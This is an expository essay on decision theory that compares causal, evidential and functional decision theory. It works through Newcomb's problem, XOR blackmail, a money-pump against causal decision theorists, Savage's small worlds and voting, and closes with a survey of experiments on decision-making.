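One objection is that a good procedure shouldn't have to make trade-offs between kinds of problem. If one procedure does well on Agent Simulates Predictor and another does well elsewhere, an agent could first work out which kind of problem she faces and then use the procedure that suits it. This combination would itself be a decision procedure, and it would do well on both kinds. It would still do badly if an author made it the procedure simulated in the ten-box problem. Wei Dai can accept that loss, as long as nobody is likely to meet such a predictor.

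Supporters of fairness also point out that work on restricted classes of problems has been productive. CDT suits one such class, and Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory grew out of work on another. A theorist can learn from a restricted class without claiming that people will face only problems of that kind.

Weighting problems by frequency also brings back the losses that a definition of fairness was supposed to exclude. If a government really did torture people for believing in FDT, that would count heavily against FDT on this measure, and an agent who cared about her own welfare would have a strong reason to use another procedure. But Yudkowsky's response to the Alphabetical Box suggests he would say that she had learned nothing about how to choose rationally.

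## How the verdicts are judged

After theorists agree on a problem and work out what each procedure recommends, they need a way to judge which recommendation is right. They use four standards, and a procedure can do well on one and badly on another.

| Standard | A procedure does badly if | What the standard assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Intuition | its advice seems clearly wrong | People can recognise a rational choice without relying on a theory |
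| Winnings | agents who use it end up poorer than other agents | Rational choices pay better on average |
| Reflective consistency | an agent who uses it would want to replace it | A rational agent has no reason to give up a rational procedure |
| Exploitability | someone else can take money from agents who use it | A rational agent doesn't hand over money when she could walk away with it |

### Intuition about the case

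Isaacs and Levinstein describe the usual method in decision theory as finding a case where two theories disagree and asking which verdict seems right. But people's intuitions differ, and Isaacs and Levinstein add that any sensible theory is best by its own measure. EDT agents maximise one kind of expected value and CDT agents another, so neither side will be troubled that it fails to maximise the other's kind.

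A theory can also change the intuitions that theorists use to test it. When Soares and Levinstein present their blackmail letter problem, they admit that some readers may be tempted to pay, and hope the temptation will fade once those readers see how FDT handles the case. If it fades for that reason, the new intuition against paying isn't independent evidence for FDT.

Another worry is that an author can influence readers by raising the stakes. MacAskill's well-known case against FDT involves a bomb. *A Trilemma Regarding Newcomblike Problems*, an online defence of FDT, gives a version in which an agent must take one of two boxes. Right is empty and costs $100. Left is free but may contain a bomb, and she will know whether it does before she chooses. A highly accurate predictor put a bomb in Left if it forecast that she would take Right in either situation. She learns that there is a bomb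 in Left. If the predictor's errors are rare enough, then under FDT she should take Left and burn to death, because agents who always take Left save $100 and hardly ever find a bomb there.

The *Trilemma* essay objects that the bomb only adds a more extreme outcome to milder cases, such as counterfactual mugging, in which FDT also recommends a certain loss. A critic of CDT could do the same by putting one cent in the open box and eternal bliss in the closed one.

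An author can test whether a verdict depends on high stakes by lowering them. Suppose Left contains a $1,000 fine instead of a bomb, and the predictor errs 1% of the time. Agents who always take Left lose $10 on average, while agents who switch to Right when they learn of the fine lose $99. FDT therefore recommends that an agent who knows the fine is there pay $1,000, when she could pay $100 by taking Right. An objection to this advice doesn't depend on the bomb. Someone who objects only when there is a bomb may be reacting to the horror of the outcome, or may not believe in a predictor as accurate as the bomb case requires. If dying is as bad as losing $10 million, FDT recommends Left only when the predictor errs less than about once in 100,000 tries.

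Supporters of one-boxing raise the stakes too. In *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, Yudkowsky asks what a two-boxer would do if her daughter had a disease that is 90% fatal. The open box holds a serum with a 20% chance of curing the daughter, and the closed box might hold one with a 95% chance.

The *Trilemma* essay also rejects the complaint that FDT agents die every time in the bomb case. It compares the complaint to calling someone foolish for taking a bet that wins $100 on heads and loses $10 on tails, on the grounds that the coin was going to land tails. But the bettor doesn't know how the coin will land, whereas the agent knows about the bomb. The comparison works only if the right time to judge the agent is before she learns about it.

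### Money won

Winnings seem a more objective standard, because theorists who disagree about which choice is rational can still agree on who wins more money. In Newcomb's problem with a 99% accurate predictor, one-boxers average $990,000 and two-boxers $11,000. Two-boxers can work this out in advance, so they knowingly make the choice whose takers average less. Critics of two-boxing sum up this argument with the taunt "why ain'cha rich?"

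The best-known reply comes from James Joyce's *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory*, in a passage that Yudkowsky quotes. In Joyce's version, a psychologist has put $1,000,000 in a person's bank account if he predicted that she would refuse an extra $1,000. Irene refuses the $1,000 and is rich, while Rachel takes it and isn't. Rachel says that she and the psychologist both knew she was the type who takes the money, so the million was never in her account and $1,000 was the most she could get. She admits that she would like to be Irene's type, but says this means "wishing for Irene's options, not sanctioning her choice."

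Yudkowsky answers that a rational person should never envy someone else's mere choice, because she could make it herself. Since the predictor pays only for the choice, he thinks the choice is all that Rachel envies. Rachel would say she envies the million in Irene's account, which she would not have gotten by refusing the $1,000. Yudkowsky and Rachel agree about who got what, but disagree about whether to credit Irene's choice for the million.

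Lewis called the dispute a standoff in *Why Ain'cha Rich*. He had hoped both sides could agree that a good enough predictor can make irrational people rich, whichever theory of rationality is true, but he found that evidential theorists can consistently deny it. Suppose the predictor announces that it will leave a million for anyone who makes the choice that is irrational according to EDT. If that choice is taking one box, one-boxers can expect a million, so one-boxing is rational according to EDT. The same reasoning applies if the choice is taking both. If EDT ranks the two equally, the predictor never leaves a million, and then taking both is better by $1,000, so they don't rank equally. The story is therefore contradictory in every case, and one-boxers can go on treating their winnings as proof that they chose rationally, which two-boxers can still deny.

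Evidential theorists need some limit on which winnings count in a theory's favor. In *Riches and Rationality*, Gallow stages a debate between Erica, who takes one box, and Chloe, who takes two. Chloe reminds Erica of an earlier game with transparent boxes, in which Erica saw that her large box was empty and took both boxes, while Fred saw a million dollars in his and took only that box. Erica thinks Fred was wrong to leave the $1,000, yet he ended up richer. She replies that she and Fred faced different choices because they had different evidence. Schwarz makes the same point with a dinner at which people who have endorsed CDT choose from a five-star menu, while people who have endorsed EDT choose between rotten rat meat and stale bread. The better dinner is no evidence for CDT, because the two groups didn't face the same choice.

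Erica, who took one box in Newcomb's problem, holds that she and Chloe, who took both, did face the same choice, since they had the same options, evidence and desires. Chloe eventually stops comparing how much money each of them ends up with and compares how much each choice added. Similarly, people don't admire an heir's investments just because he is rich. Chloe got $1,000 more by taking both boxes than she would have by taking one, and Erica would also have got $1,000 more if she had taken both.

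Chloe compares each result with what the other option would have given, because the change in a player's wealth over the game isn't a proper measure. If the predictor had paid the million into Erica's bank account the day before, leaving the $1,000 wouldn't have changed her wealth at all.

Another of Gallow's games shows a drawback of this measure. Envelope Y always contains $20. Envelope X contains $100 if the predictor forecast Y and nothing if it forecast X, and the predictor is 90% reliable. People who take X average $10, and people who take Y get $20. Chloe calculates that someone who takes X gives up $10 on average, because Y would have paid $20. Someone who takes Y gives up $70, because X would have paid $90 on average. So she says X is the rational choice, although she expects to end up with half as much money as Erica. Causal theorists can use her measure to answer the taunt consistently,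 but only if they deny that rational people should expect to end up richer.

### XOR blackmail and the time of scoring

Even a plain count of money depends on when the counting starts, as Soares and Levinstein's *XOR blackmail* shows. The case is named after the logical term "exclusive or", because the agent gets the blackmail letter if and only if either the house has termites, which cost $1,000,000, or the agent will pay $1,000 on receiving the letter, but not both. They don't say how common termites are, so suppose that 1% of houses have them, whatever the owner's policy.

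| | 100 owners who would pay | 100 owners who would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Owners who get a letter | 99 | 1 |
| Average loss among those who get one | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Average loss among those who don't | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Average loss among all 100 | $10,990 | $10,000 |

If scoring starts when the letter arrives, payers do better by $999,000. If it starts earlier and includes everyone, refusers do better by $990 on average. The results differ because payers get the letter only when their house is sound and refusers only when it is infested, even though one house in a hundred is infested in both groups.

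EDT recommends paying because it uses the second row of the table. An evidential theorist can defend this by saying that the agent already has a letter, so averages that include people without one don't describe her. CDT and FDT still recommend refusing. CDT's calculation doesn't need to include the other 99 owners, because paying removes no termites. In Soares and Levinstein's formula for FDT, payers lose the $1,000 even when no letter comes. That would make their average loss $11,000, but refusing is still better.

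Isaacs and Levinstein get a similar result without a predictor. Kidnappers toss a fair coin and will torture their captive, John, if it landed tails. In each of two rounds they show him a light, which is red 90% of the time after tails and 10% after heads. Whenever he sees red, he may pay $1 to make sure any later light is red too. They then erase his memory of the round. He sees a red light and knows that he decides the same way every time.

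Suppose this happens 200 times and the coin lands each way 100 times. If John never pays, he sees 180 red lights after tails and 20 after heads, so a red light means a 90% chance of torture. If he always pays, he sees 189 after tails and 29 after heads, so the chance falls to about 87%. Under EDT, he should therefore pay. But paying lowers the chance only by adding red lights, and he is tortured in 100 of the 200 cases either way.

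These figures give every red light equal weight, which some philosophers dispute when a person can have the same experience twice. Isaacs and Levinstein avoid the dispute with a variant in which the two lights differ in brightness. They conclude that the argument from winnings, which supports EDT in Newcomb's problem, counts against it here. An evidential theorist could resist this conclusion only by averaging over red lights instead of captives, which is hard to defend because John cares about whether he is tortured.

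### Wanting a different procedure

An EDT agent who hears about the blackmailer before it has made any forecast can calculate her expected losses, shown in the last row of the table. She expects to lose $10,990 if she remains someone who would pay and $10,000 if she becomes someone who would refuse. By her own procedure, she should spend up to $990 to become someone who would refuse.

A procedure is *reflectively consistent* if an agent who uses it would choose to keep it when able to replace it. CDT also fails this test, because it recommends committing to one box before the forecast if the agent can. Yudkowsky notes that a computer program with access to its own code could easily make such a commitment. In *Timeless Decision Theory* he claims that, on a large class of problems, EDT and CDT agents who could rewrite themselves would choose to imitate an agent who uses his theory.

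With this test, Yudkowsky can also answer Nozick, who had asked one-boxers how Newcomb's problem differs from cases where a gene influences the choice. The two problems differ by CDT's own standards, because a CDT agent has a reason to commit herself to one-boxing. She has no reason to commit herself to avoiding chewing gum, since a commitment wouldn't change her genes.

An agent can have good reason to become someone who chooses badly, for example if a predictor rewards people for choosing alphabetically. Similarly, Rachel can wish she had been the kind of person who refuses the $1,000 and still think she was right to take it.

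Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, accept that some changes of mind are harmless. A CDT agent who would commit to taking one box before the predictor's scan but takes both afterwards can point out that she can no longer influence the contents. An EDT agent who changes her mind after looking into transparent boxes can point out that her choice is no longer evidence about what is in them.

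The *Trilemma* essay imagines the agent arguing with her future self the day before she faces the transparent boxes. The present self wants the future one to leave the $1,000, since that is the only way she is likely to get the million. The future self replies that by then the million will already be there or not, and the choice will be hers. The essay sides with the present self, because agents who follow her advice are generally better off. *On Functional Decision Theory* identifies the main idea behind FDT as judging a pattern of behaviour by how good it is for the agent. A causal theorist can accept that the pattern benefits the agent and still ask why that should determine her choice once the boxes' contents are fixed.

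The verdict can also depend on how early the earlier self is. Oesterheld and Conitzer consider a version of CDT whose agents follow whatever plan they would have wanted to commit to before the first decision in the story. Suppose the predictor scans an agent on Friday, and she chooses her boxes on Saturday. If Saturday's choice is the first decision in the story, she takes both boxes. If she also decided on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, the first decision comes before the scan, so she takes only one box, even though the peppermint shouldn't affect her choice.

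### Exploiting an agent

Two-boxers leave Newcomb's problem with less than one-boxers, but they don't lose anything they had. A CDT agent also wouldn't pay more than $1,000 to play, since she expects the closed box to be empty. Oesterheld and Conitzer wanted a case in which a CDT agent loses money when she could have declined to play. They think such a case is more serious because other people have a reason to set it up.

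In their case, a seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and an agent may buy one box or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that he predicted she would not buy, and his predictions are right 75% of the time. She can't randomize her choice in a way that he is unable to predict.

Let p₀, p₁ and p₂ be her credences that he predicted she would buy nothing, box 1 or box 2. Box 1 contains money unless he predicted she would buy it, and the same goes for box 2:

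P(money in box 1) = p₀ + p₂

P(money in box 2) = p₀ + p₁

Since p₀ + p₁ + p₂ = 1, the two probabilities add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one is 50% or more. The prediction is already fixed, so under CDT that box is worth at least $1.50 to her, and buying it has an expected gain of at least $0.50. So under CDT she should buy a box.

But whichever box she buys has only a 25% chance of containing the $3, so buyers get back an average of $0.75 for their $1, a loss of $0.25. EDT recommends buying nothing, and so does FDT if the seller's forecast comes from a model of the buyer's reasoning. The agent agrees with the seller as soon as she has paid, because she can then infer from her purchase that the box is probably empty.

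The design is close to the Frustrater, where Spencer and Wells think the agent should take the $40 envelope, but here the agent ends up poorer than if she had bought nothing. It is also harder for her to use Rachel's reply, that $1,000 was the most she was ever going to get, because the buyer could have kept her dollar.

A causal theorist can still object to the expected loss of $0.25, because it is calculated from the probability of finding money given that the agent buys a particular box, which is the kind of probability that EDT uses and CDT rejects. To avoid this objection, Oesterheld and Conitzer add a step that produces a guaranteed loss. The seller makes his prediction on Sunday and will sell the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday he offers to cancel the sale for $0.20. The agent can't commit in advance to what she will do on Tuesday, but she knows she will follow CDT and buy a box. On Monday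 she treats that purchase like any other future event and expects to lose $0.25 on it. So she pays the $0.20, although she could have kept all her money by refusing both offers.

A *Dutch book* is a set of offers that leads someone into a guaranteed loss. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that an agent who used EDT on Monday would also pay to cancel if she knew she would use CDT on Tuesday, so they blame the loss on Tuesday's choice.

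### How causal theorists can reply

Oesterheld and Conitzer argue that the seller needs only a slight advantage over chance, in reply to a possible objection from defenders of CDT that nobody could predict them well enough to run such a scheme. If he is right 55% of the time, he can put $2.10 in the boxes instead of $3. A CDT agent still expects to gain at least $0.05 but loses about $0.055 on average. Oesterheld and Conitzer cite an online rock-paper-scissors program that had reportedly won 61% more often than it lost in about 2.2 million rounds against people. And anyone with the source code of a deterministic program can predict it perfectly.

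The agent could defend herself by tossing a coin, but under CDT this is never strictly better, so an agent who breaks ties alphabetically follows CDT and still loses. The seller could also watch her and empty both boxes if he sees her toss a coin. Tossing it would then cause her to lose, so under CDT she should not do it.

Another reply is that CDT was never meant for such situations, so judging it by them is like testing a car underwater. Oesterheld and Conitzer admit they can say little against this. But their case closely resembles Newcomb's problem, which causal theorists use to show what is distinctive about CDT, so it would be odd to accept one and dismiss the other.

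A causal theorist could also defend the purchase itself. On Chloe's measure, people who decline the offer waste an opportunity. The seller has usually predicted that they will decline, so they leave behind two boxes with $3 in each, either of which they could have bought for $1. This defense is consistent with what Chloe says about the envelopes, but it implies that people who kept their money should have joined the group that loses it. The $0.20 fee is even harder to defend, because the agent pays it to protect herself from a choice she will consider rational on Tuesday. In Newcomb's problem, the scan explains why her view changes. Here the prediction was fixed on Sunday, and nothing happens between Monday and Tuesday to explain the change.

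Other replies change the theory. Some causal theorists require a choice to be *ratifiable*, meaning it still looks best once the agent is certain she will make it. This doesn't help, because no option here is ratifiable. If she is certain to buy one box, the other looks better, and if she is certain to buy neither, both are probably full, so buying one looks better. Following a plan made on Monday would save her the $0.20, but it wouldn't help with the original offer, where she makes only one decision.

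Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest a more promising change, which is to have the agent consider several sets of credences instead of one, including a set on which box 1 is probably empty and a set on which box 2 is. If she judges each option by the credences that make it look worst, she buys nothing. She still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because taking both gets her an extra $1,000 whichever credences she uses.

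Spencer and Wells's narrower rule also avoids the loss, because it applies only when an agent can know both what she will choose and that her choice maximises causal expected value. The buyer can't know both, so the rule doesn't tell her to buy a box. Oesterheld and Conitzer call their case "a devastating counterexample to orthodox, two-boxing CDT". The qualifier "orthodox" is needed because a causal theorist who accepts either change can avoid the loss and still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

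Other people can exploit EDT agents too. An EDT agent pays the termite blackmailer. She would also pay not to learn the forecast in Newcomb's problem, so someone could charge her up to $998,999 to keep it secret, according to the *Trilemma* essay. Conitzer himself published a Dutch book against EDT in 2015, using a puzzle about memory loss. An evidential theorist who uses the two-box seller against CDT therefore has to explain why these losses don't count equally against EDT.

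## Artificial cases and realistic ones

The case in which a seller profits from CDT agents requires two boxes, a seller who can predict the customer's choice well, and a customer who can't choose at random. Real purchases don't meet these conditions. Theorists still prefer such cases to everyday ones because they leave out complications, much as physicists study a ball on a frictionless slope before they add friction.

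An artificial case can isolate one factor. When people disagree about which of two jobs to take, the source may be pay, hours, colleagues or prospects. In Newcomb's problem, the description fixes the payoffs and the forecaster's record, so people who accept it and still disagree are disagreeing mainly about how to choose. The description also includes the numbers, so anyone can check a procedure's result with arithmetic.

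Artificial cases also expose errors that chance would hide, because a theorist can calculate an agent's expected loss before she spends anything. When the seller's forecasts are right 55% of the time, a CDT agent loses about $0.055 per purchase on average, but each purchase either gains her $1.10 or costs her $1. She would need to buy about 1,400 boxes before her expected loss per purchase was twice the standard error of her average result.

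Some of the strangeness of Newcomb's problem is also unnecessary. Gallow, in *Newcomb's Problem, edited by Arif Ahmed*, retells the story with a forecaster who is right only 60% of the time. The forecaster, an evil genius, has given the player an envelope containing a cheque, and the player can now pay her £1,000 or keep the money. The cheque is for £1,000,000 if she predicted that the player would pay, and for £1,000 if she didn't. Since 60% is well above the break-even accuracy of about 50.05%, EDT still recommends paying, while CDT recommends keeping the money.

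### When nobody will ever face the problem

Someone could accept all this and still ignore Newcomb's problem. Suppose she believes that one-boxing is right, so that taking both boxes would cost her $979,000 in expectation. If her chance of ever meeting such a predictor is one in a billion, using CDT costs her on average about a tenth of a cent. Oesterheld and Conitzer describe this argument and cite discussions by the philosopher David Gauthier in 1989 and by Ahmed, in the section of *Evidence, Decision and Causality* titled "Deflationary responses".

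The argument addresses which procedure is worth using but doesn't settle which one is correct. A method of addition that gives wrong answers only for numbers of more than twenty digits would work for any shopper, but it would still be incorrect. A theorist who wants to know what makes a choice rational has to care about such failures, while someone choosing a habit for daily life can reasonably ignore them.

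Harmful cases may not stay rare. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that if an agent will voluntarily hand over money in some situation, other people have an incentive to put her in it. Few people would want to be Newcomb's predictor, who gives money away, but the seller in their example, who offers two boxes, makes a profit. How often a case arises can therefore depend on which decision procedure people use. This complicates Wei Dai's proposal to weight problems by frequency, because the weights may change once people adopt the procedure that does best under the old weights.

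The incentive is limited because a seller needs customers who follow CDT, and a person who keeps finding empty boxes will probably stop buying them whatever her theory recommends. A computer program that can't revise its procedure is easier to exploit.

Intuitions about rare cases may also be unreliable. People learn to make sensible choices in situations where the act that indicates a good outcome also helps cause it, as studying for an exam does. In Newcomb's problem, the act that indicates a good outcome is not the one with the better effects, so experience gives little guidance about which to choose.

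People may also answer a more familiar question than the one the author asked. In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant picks one of three doors, one of which hides a prize. The host, who knows where the prize is, always opens a losing door that she didn't pick and offers to let her switch to the remaining one. Switching wins two times out of three. If he made the offer only to people who had picked the prize, switching would always lose. Someone who refuses to switch because "he's trying to trick me" may be right about game shows, but she has rejected the stipulation that he always makes the offer, so her answer is not evidence about the problem as stated.

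### Savage's small worlds

Realistic problems leave things out too. In *The Foundations of Statistics*, the statistician Savage (1972, first published in 1954) imagines that a person makes only one decision, how to live, once and for all. Any decision she actually considers is a small piece of this one. Savage calls the description she works with a *small world*.

Each state of a small world stands for many states of a larger one. Suppose a cook wants to know whether the only brown egg in a dozen is rotten. "The brown egg is rotten" is a complete state of her small world, but it leaves open which of the other eleven eggs are rotten, so it covers 2¹¹, or 2,048, states of the whole dozen. She has merged states that differ in ways she doesn't care about. Savage also allows a person to drop states altogether when she regards them as virtually impossible. The usual table for Newcomb's problem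 merges all the ways the predictor might work and drops the possibility that the predictor is a fraud.

Outcomes are coarse as well, because an outcome that looks certain can itself be a gamble. In Savage's example, a man called Jones can buy a sedan for $1,000, buy a convertible for $1,000, or keep his money. The convertible is a good buy only if he gets the long vacation he hopes for somewhere warm, and either car is a mistake if someone in his family falls ill and he needs the cash.

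In another of Savage's examples, a person is going on a picnic and can afford either a bathing suit or a tennis racket. Suppose, to add some numbers, that she values owning the suit at 6 and the racket at 5. On this description she should buy the suit, but the description leaves out the fact that she doesn't know where the picnic will be.

| | Picnic by the water (30%) | Picnic inland (70%) | Expected value |
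|---|---|---|---|
| Buy the bathing suit | 10 | 0 | 3 |
| Buy the tennis racket | 1 | 6 | 4.5 |

With this detail included, she should buy the racket. Her original 6 came from imagining a swim, and the small world left out the chance that there would be nowhere to swim.

Savage also found that a small world can be perfectly orderly and still give the wrong probabilities. Suppose a person's credence in rain is 40%, and she can have a ticket that wins an umbrella if it rains or one that wins an umbrella if it stays dry. The umbrella is worth 3 to her in the rain and 1 otherwise. The first ticket is worth 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 and the second 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, so she takes the first. An observer who treats "an umbrella" as the same prize in both cases will conclude that she thinks rain is more likely than not. Savage's formula for the probability Q that the observer would infer is:

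Q(B) = P(B) × (average advantage of the prize if B) / (average advantage of the prize overall)

For rain this gives 0.4 × 3 / 1.8, or two thirds, although her credence is 40%. Savage calls a small world a *microcosm* if it satisfies his rules for consistent preference and its probabilities match those of the larger world. If it satisfies the rules but its probabilities don't match, it is a *pseudo-microcosm*, and the mismatch can't be detected from within the small world. (His rules require more than two states, but the error is the same.)

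Savage holds that using the larger of two worlds does no harm in principle. This suggests that when someone applies a small case to a larger situation, the verdict should stay the same as she adds relevant detail. The smoking lesion fails this test as a case against EDT, because EDT's advice changes once the agent takes her urge to smoke into account. Newcomb's problem does much better. If the player suspects that the predictor is a fraud who always leaves the closed box empty, EDT still recommends taking one box until she is about 99.9% sure of the fraud, and CDT recommends taking both however sure she is. An author may stipulate that some detail is absent, but then she can't apply the verdict to situations where it is present.

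Detail that doesn't affect the payoffs should never change a verdict, but under some rules it can. Someone who treats every listed state as equally likely gives an egg a 1/2 chance of being rotten if the states are "good" and "rotten", and a 2/3 chance if the author divides "rotten" into "rotten and brown" and "rotten and white". *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) includes a condition called "Coarse-Graining Invariance" among its axioms for choosing. The rule it discusses compares options only by their best and worst results, which stay the same when an author splits a state in two.

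The test doesn't determine how much detail an author should include. Savage could give no general criteria for choosing a small world and thought the choice was a matter of judgement and experience. In *Bounded rationality and small worlds*, Grant and Quiggin (2008) look for conditions under which a person's limited picture of the world is good enough for a particular decision, even though she may later become aware of more. The thesis *Rationality, decisions and large worlds* identifies three kinds of uncertainty that Savage's small worlds can't accommodate. An agent may have no single set of probabilities, may not know what an option would lead to in a given state, or may have an incomplete list of states. Decision theorists rule out all three by stipulation when they write test problems.

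Binmore (2017) writes in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory* that Savage considered it "preposterous" to apply his theory outside a small world, and that modern followers apply it everywhere. Savage used the word more narrowly, for the demand that a person plan her whole life in every detail, which no one can do. He still used that impossible decision as the standard for judging smaller ones.

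### One game at three levels of realism

The Prisoner's Dilemma shows what happens to a test problem as it becomes more realistic. Each of two players can cooperate by paying 1 to give the other 2, or defect by keeping the money. The table shows one player's result.

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 1 | −1 |
| Defect | 2 | 0 |

CDT recommends defecting, because it gains her 1 whatever the other player does. For EDT, let r be the probability that the other player's choice matches hers, whichever choice she makes:

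V(cooperate) = r × 1 + (1 − r) × (−1) = 2r − 1

V(defect) = r × 0 + (1 − r) × 2 = 2 − 2r

Cooperating has the higher value when 4r is greater than 3, so EDT cooperates only when r is above 3/4.

In the first case, the other player is an exact copy of her, so r is 1, cooperating is worth 1 and defecting is worth 0. EDT and FDT both recommend cooperating. The case needs only a few more stipulations. Both copies must receive the same information, since a label saying "Player 1" or "Player 2" could lead them to different choices. They also mustn't randomise independently, because two copies who each tossed a fair coin would choose the same action only half the time.

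If the other player is merely a similar person, the author has to find a value for r, and can't get it from a record of how often people match. If 90% of people cooperate and everyone chooses independently, two players will match 82% of the time, which is above 3/4. But the other player has a 90% chance of cooperating whatever the agent does, so cooperating is worth 0.8 to her and defecting is worth 1.8. As with a predictor, EDT requires a separate probability of matching for each option. Here the probabilities are 90% if she cooperates and 10% if she defects, and they would have to add up to more than 150% for EDT to favor cooperating.

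Similarity by itself may also be weak evidence. Suppose the agent thinks she and the other player come from a population in which a fixed share of people cooperate, and that every share from 0 to 100% is equally likely. Whichever choice she makes, the probability that the other player makes the same one is 2/3. That is below the threshold, so EDT recommends defecting.

The player needs some reason to think that the other player reasons as she does. Let s be her credence that they will reach the same decision by the same reasoning, and suppose that otherwise their choices are independent. EDT and FDT then both cooperate when s is above 1/2. If the players match because of a shared upbringing that doesn't affect how they reason, the correlation can lead EDT, but not FDT, to cooperate. The author therefore has to say where the similarity comes from, which was obvious when the other player was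 a copy.

The payoffs also become harder to specify, because people tend to care about those who resemble them. Cooperating lowers the agent's payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2. If she values the other player's gains at more than half her own, even CDT recommends cooperating, and the game no longer distinguishes between the procedures.

Voting is a version of this problem with very many players. Arbital's *Newcomblike decision problems* calls it perhaps the most realistic example, since a large electorate probably includes people similar to any given voter. Gallow makes the same connection. A citizen who finds herself going to vote has evidence that others like her are going too, although her own vote almost certainly won't decide the result.

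Elections have different stakes from the two-player game, so the 3/4 threshold does not apply. Suppose a citizen's side has a million supporters, she values victory at 50,000 times the trouble of voting, and each extra vote raises her side's chance of winning by one in ten million. The causal benefit of her vote is then 0.005 times the trouble, so under CDT she should stay at home.

Now suppose she has seen a survey of 1,000 fellow supporters and treats herself as one more respondent. If she thought every level of turnout equally likely before the survey, her decision changes her estimate of turnout by 1/1,003, or about 0.1 percentage points, which is about 1,000 votes among a million supporters. She values those votes at about five times the trouble of voting, so EDT recommends voting.

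That verdict depends on what the author says about the other side. Suppose the other side has 900,000 supporters, and whatever raises turnout on one side raises it equally on the other. Her decision to vote is now also evidence of about 900 more votes against her candidate. The net gain is about 100 votes, which is worth half the trouble of voting, so EDT recommends staying at home. EDT's original advice therefore fails the test of added detail, and a survey of her own side could not have revealed this.

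FDT's recommendation depends on how many citizens decide by the same procedure as she does. With these figures, she should vote if there are more than 200 of them, counting herself. But people vote out of habit or duty, or stay home because of the rain, and nobody knows how to count those who share her procedure. A commenter on *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* argues that FDT therefore gives no clear way to value a vote, and that people vote because it makes them feel good and earns them approval, both of which are effects of voting. Another commenter thinks people's behaviour fits FDT better than it fits CDT or EDT. But if the good feeling outweighs the trouble of voting, all three theories recommend it, so turnout can't show which one people use.

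### Are such problems common?

Whether Newcomb-like problems are common depends on how one defines them. Arbital's definition includes any problem in which the agent's choice correlates with the outcome other than through the act's physical consequences, which makes them very common. Gallow reports that the philosopher José Luis Bermúdez counts a decision as a Newcomb problem only if EDT and CDT disagree about it, and denies that realistic decisions ever meet this condition. Bermúdez's reason, which is close to the tickle defence, is that a real agent can gather the readily available evidence about the prediction before she chooses.

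Gallow expects many readers to find this surprising. Besides voters, he mentions Calvinists, who believe that God settled long ago who will go to heaven, and that people who resist temptation are more likely to be among the chosen. Because they believe this, each temptation gives them a choice between a present pleasure and good news about their fate, even if the theology is false. Bermúdez accepts that people face choices like these, but he would expect a Calvinist who already knows her own character to learn little from one more act of restraint. That is plausible for someone with a long record of giving in or holding out, but less plausible for a voter, because knowing her own mind doesn't tell her how many of her fellow supporters think as she does.

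Other contributors to the collection Gallow reviews use different definitions. Huw Price and Yang Liu argue that the player should regard paying the evil genius as causing the earlier prediction. CDT would then agree with EDT, so the case they call Newcomb's problem doesn't count as one under Bermúdez's definition. Some people say such problems are common and others say they never happen, but both groups may have the same situations in mind.

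The usual argument that such cases are common is that people predict one another's behavior. *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* claims that people constantly reveal which rules they follow, and gives the example of an employer who hires only applicants he expects not to slack off. Suppose a job is worth 100 to a worker and slacking off adds another 10. Even if the employer is a poor judge of character, and hires 60% of diligent applicants and 50% of slackers, diligent applicants do better, averaging 60 to the slackers' 55. But once a worker has the job, she gains 10 by slacking off. EDT and CDT recommend that she do so, for the same reason that they advise the hitchhiker not to pay after the ride.

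The essay describes this as a need to commit in advance. A commenter replied that people generally can't, since someone who resolves today to wash the dishes tomorrow still has to decide tomorrow whether to wash them. In practice, an employer can also dismiss a slacker or give her a bad reference, so CDT often recommends working hard anyway. People may therefore read each other's character very often without creating many cases in which the procedures disagree.

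It is also unclear what FDT recommends when the driver makes the prediction by reading the hitchhiker's face. A commenter on the same essay argued that FDT would not recommend paying a human driver, because he looks at expressions that are correlated with her decision but doesn't run her decision procedure. Someone replied that one person may still predict another well, and the commenter answered that accuracy isn't what matters in FDT. In the commenter's view, the driver detects the hitchhiker's own belief about whether she will pay, so she would do best to believe that she will and then keep her money. The commenter later became less sure, because that belief might itself be an output of the hitchhiker's decision procedure.

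FDT's recommendation depends on that last possibility, so the author has to say how the hitchhiker formed her belief. If she formed it in the desert by running the same procedure she will use to decide in the city, the driver sees the result of that earlier run in her face, and FDT recommends paying. If she simply has a high opinion of herself, the driver's forecast doesn't depend on her procedure, and FDT recommends keeping the money.

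An FDT agent who doesn't know which is true should pay if her credence in the first is above about 0.1%, which is close to the threshold when a predictor might be running a copy of her. The worker has far less at stake. Working hard gains her 5 if the employer's impression depends on how she reasons. If it doesn't, and she has a 55% chance of being hired either way, working hard loses her 5.5. She should work hard only if she is more than about 52% sure that the impression depends on how she reasons, and neither of them has an obvious way to find out.

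## What happens when the problems are put to people and language models

A theorist can stipulate that the agent believes the problem's description, but an experimenter can't guarantee that a real subject does. Someone who reads about Newcomb's predictor and takes both boxes may be following CDT, or she may be following EDT and doubt that anyone could predict her. Her answer depends on both how she makes decisions and which problem she thinks she is facing, so the experimenter can't tell from the answer alone which theory she follows.

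Some questions have an agreed answer. Anyone who knows the standard theories should say that EDT recommends taking one box in the usual version of Newcomb's problem, whatever she thinks of EDT. If she doesn't, she has made a mistake or misread the question. But if the experimenter asks which theory she accepts, or how many boxes she would take, her answer shows at most which procedure she favours, and nobody can mark it wrong without first settling the dispute between the theories.

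### Experiments without a best answer

Hullman and colleagues checked how often researchers who claim that people chose badly had given those people enough information to find the best choice. They examined 46 studies, published between 2018 and 2021, of people making decisions with help from an AI system. Seven dealt only with perceptions or tastes, such as reactions to music recommendations. In the other 39, the researchers drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions, for instance that people relied too much on the AI.

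Only 10 of those 39 studies (26%) gave participants a well-defined problem, and three of the 10 did so only in some conditions. Four others reported too little detail to tell. The remaining 25 didn't give participants enough information to work out the best response.

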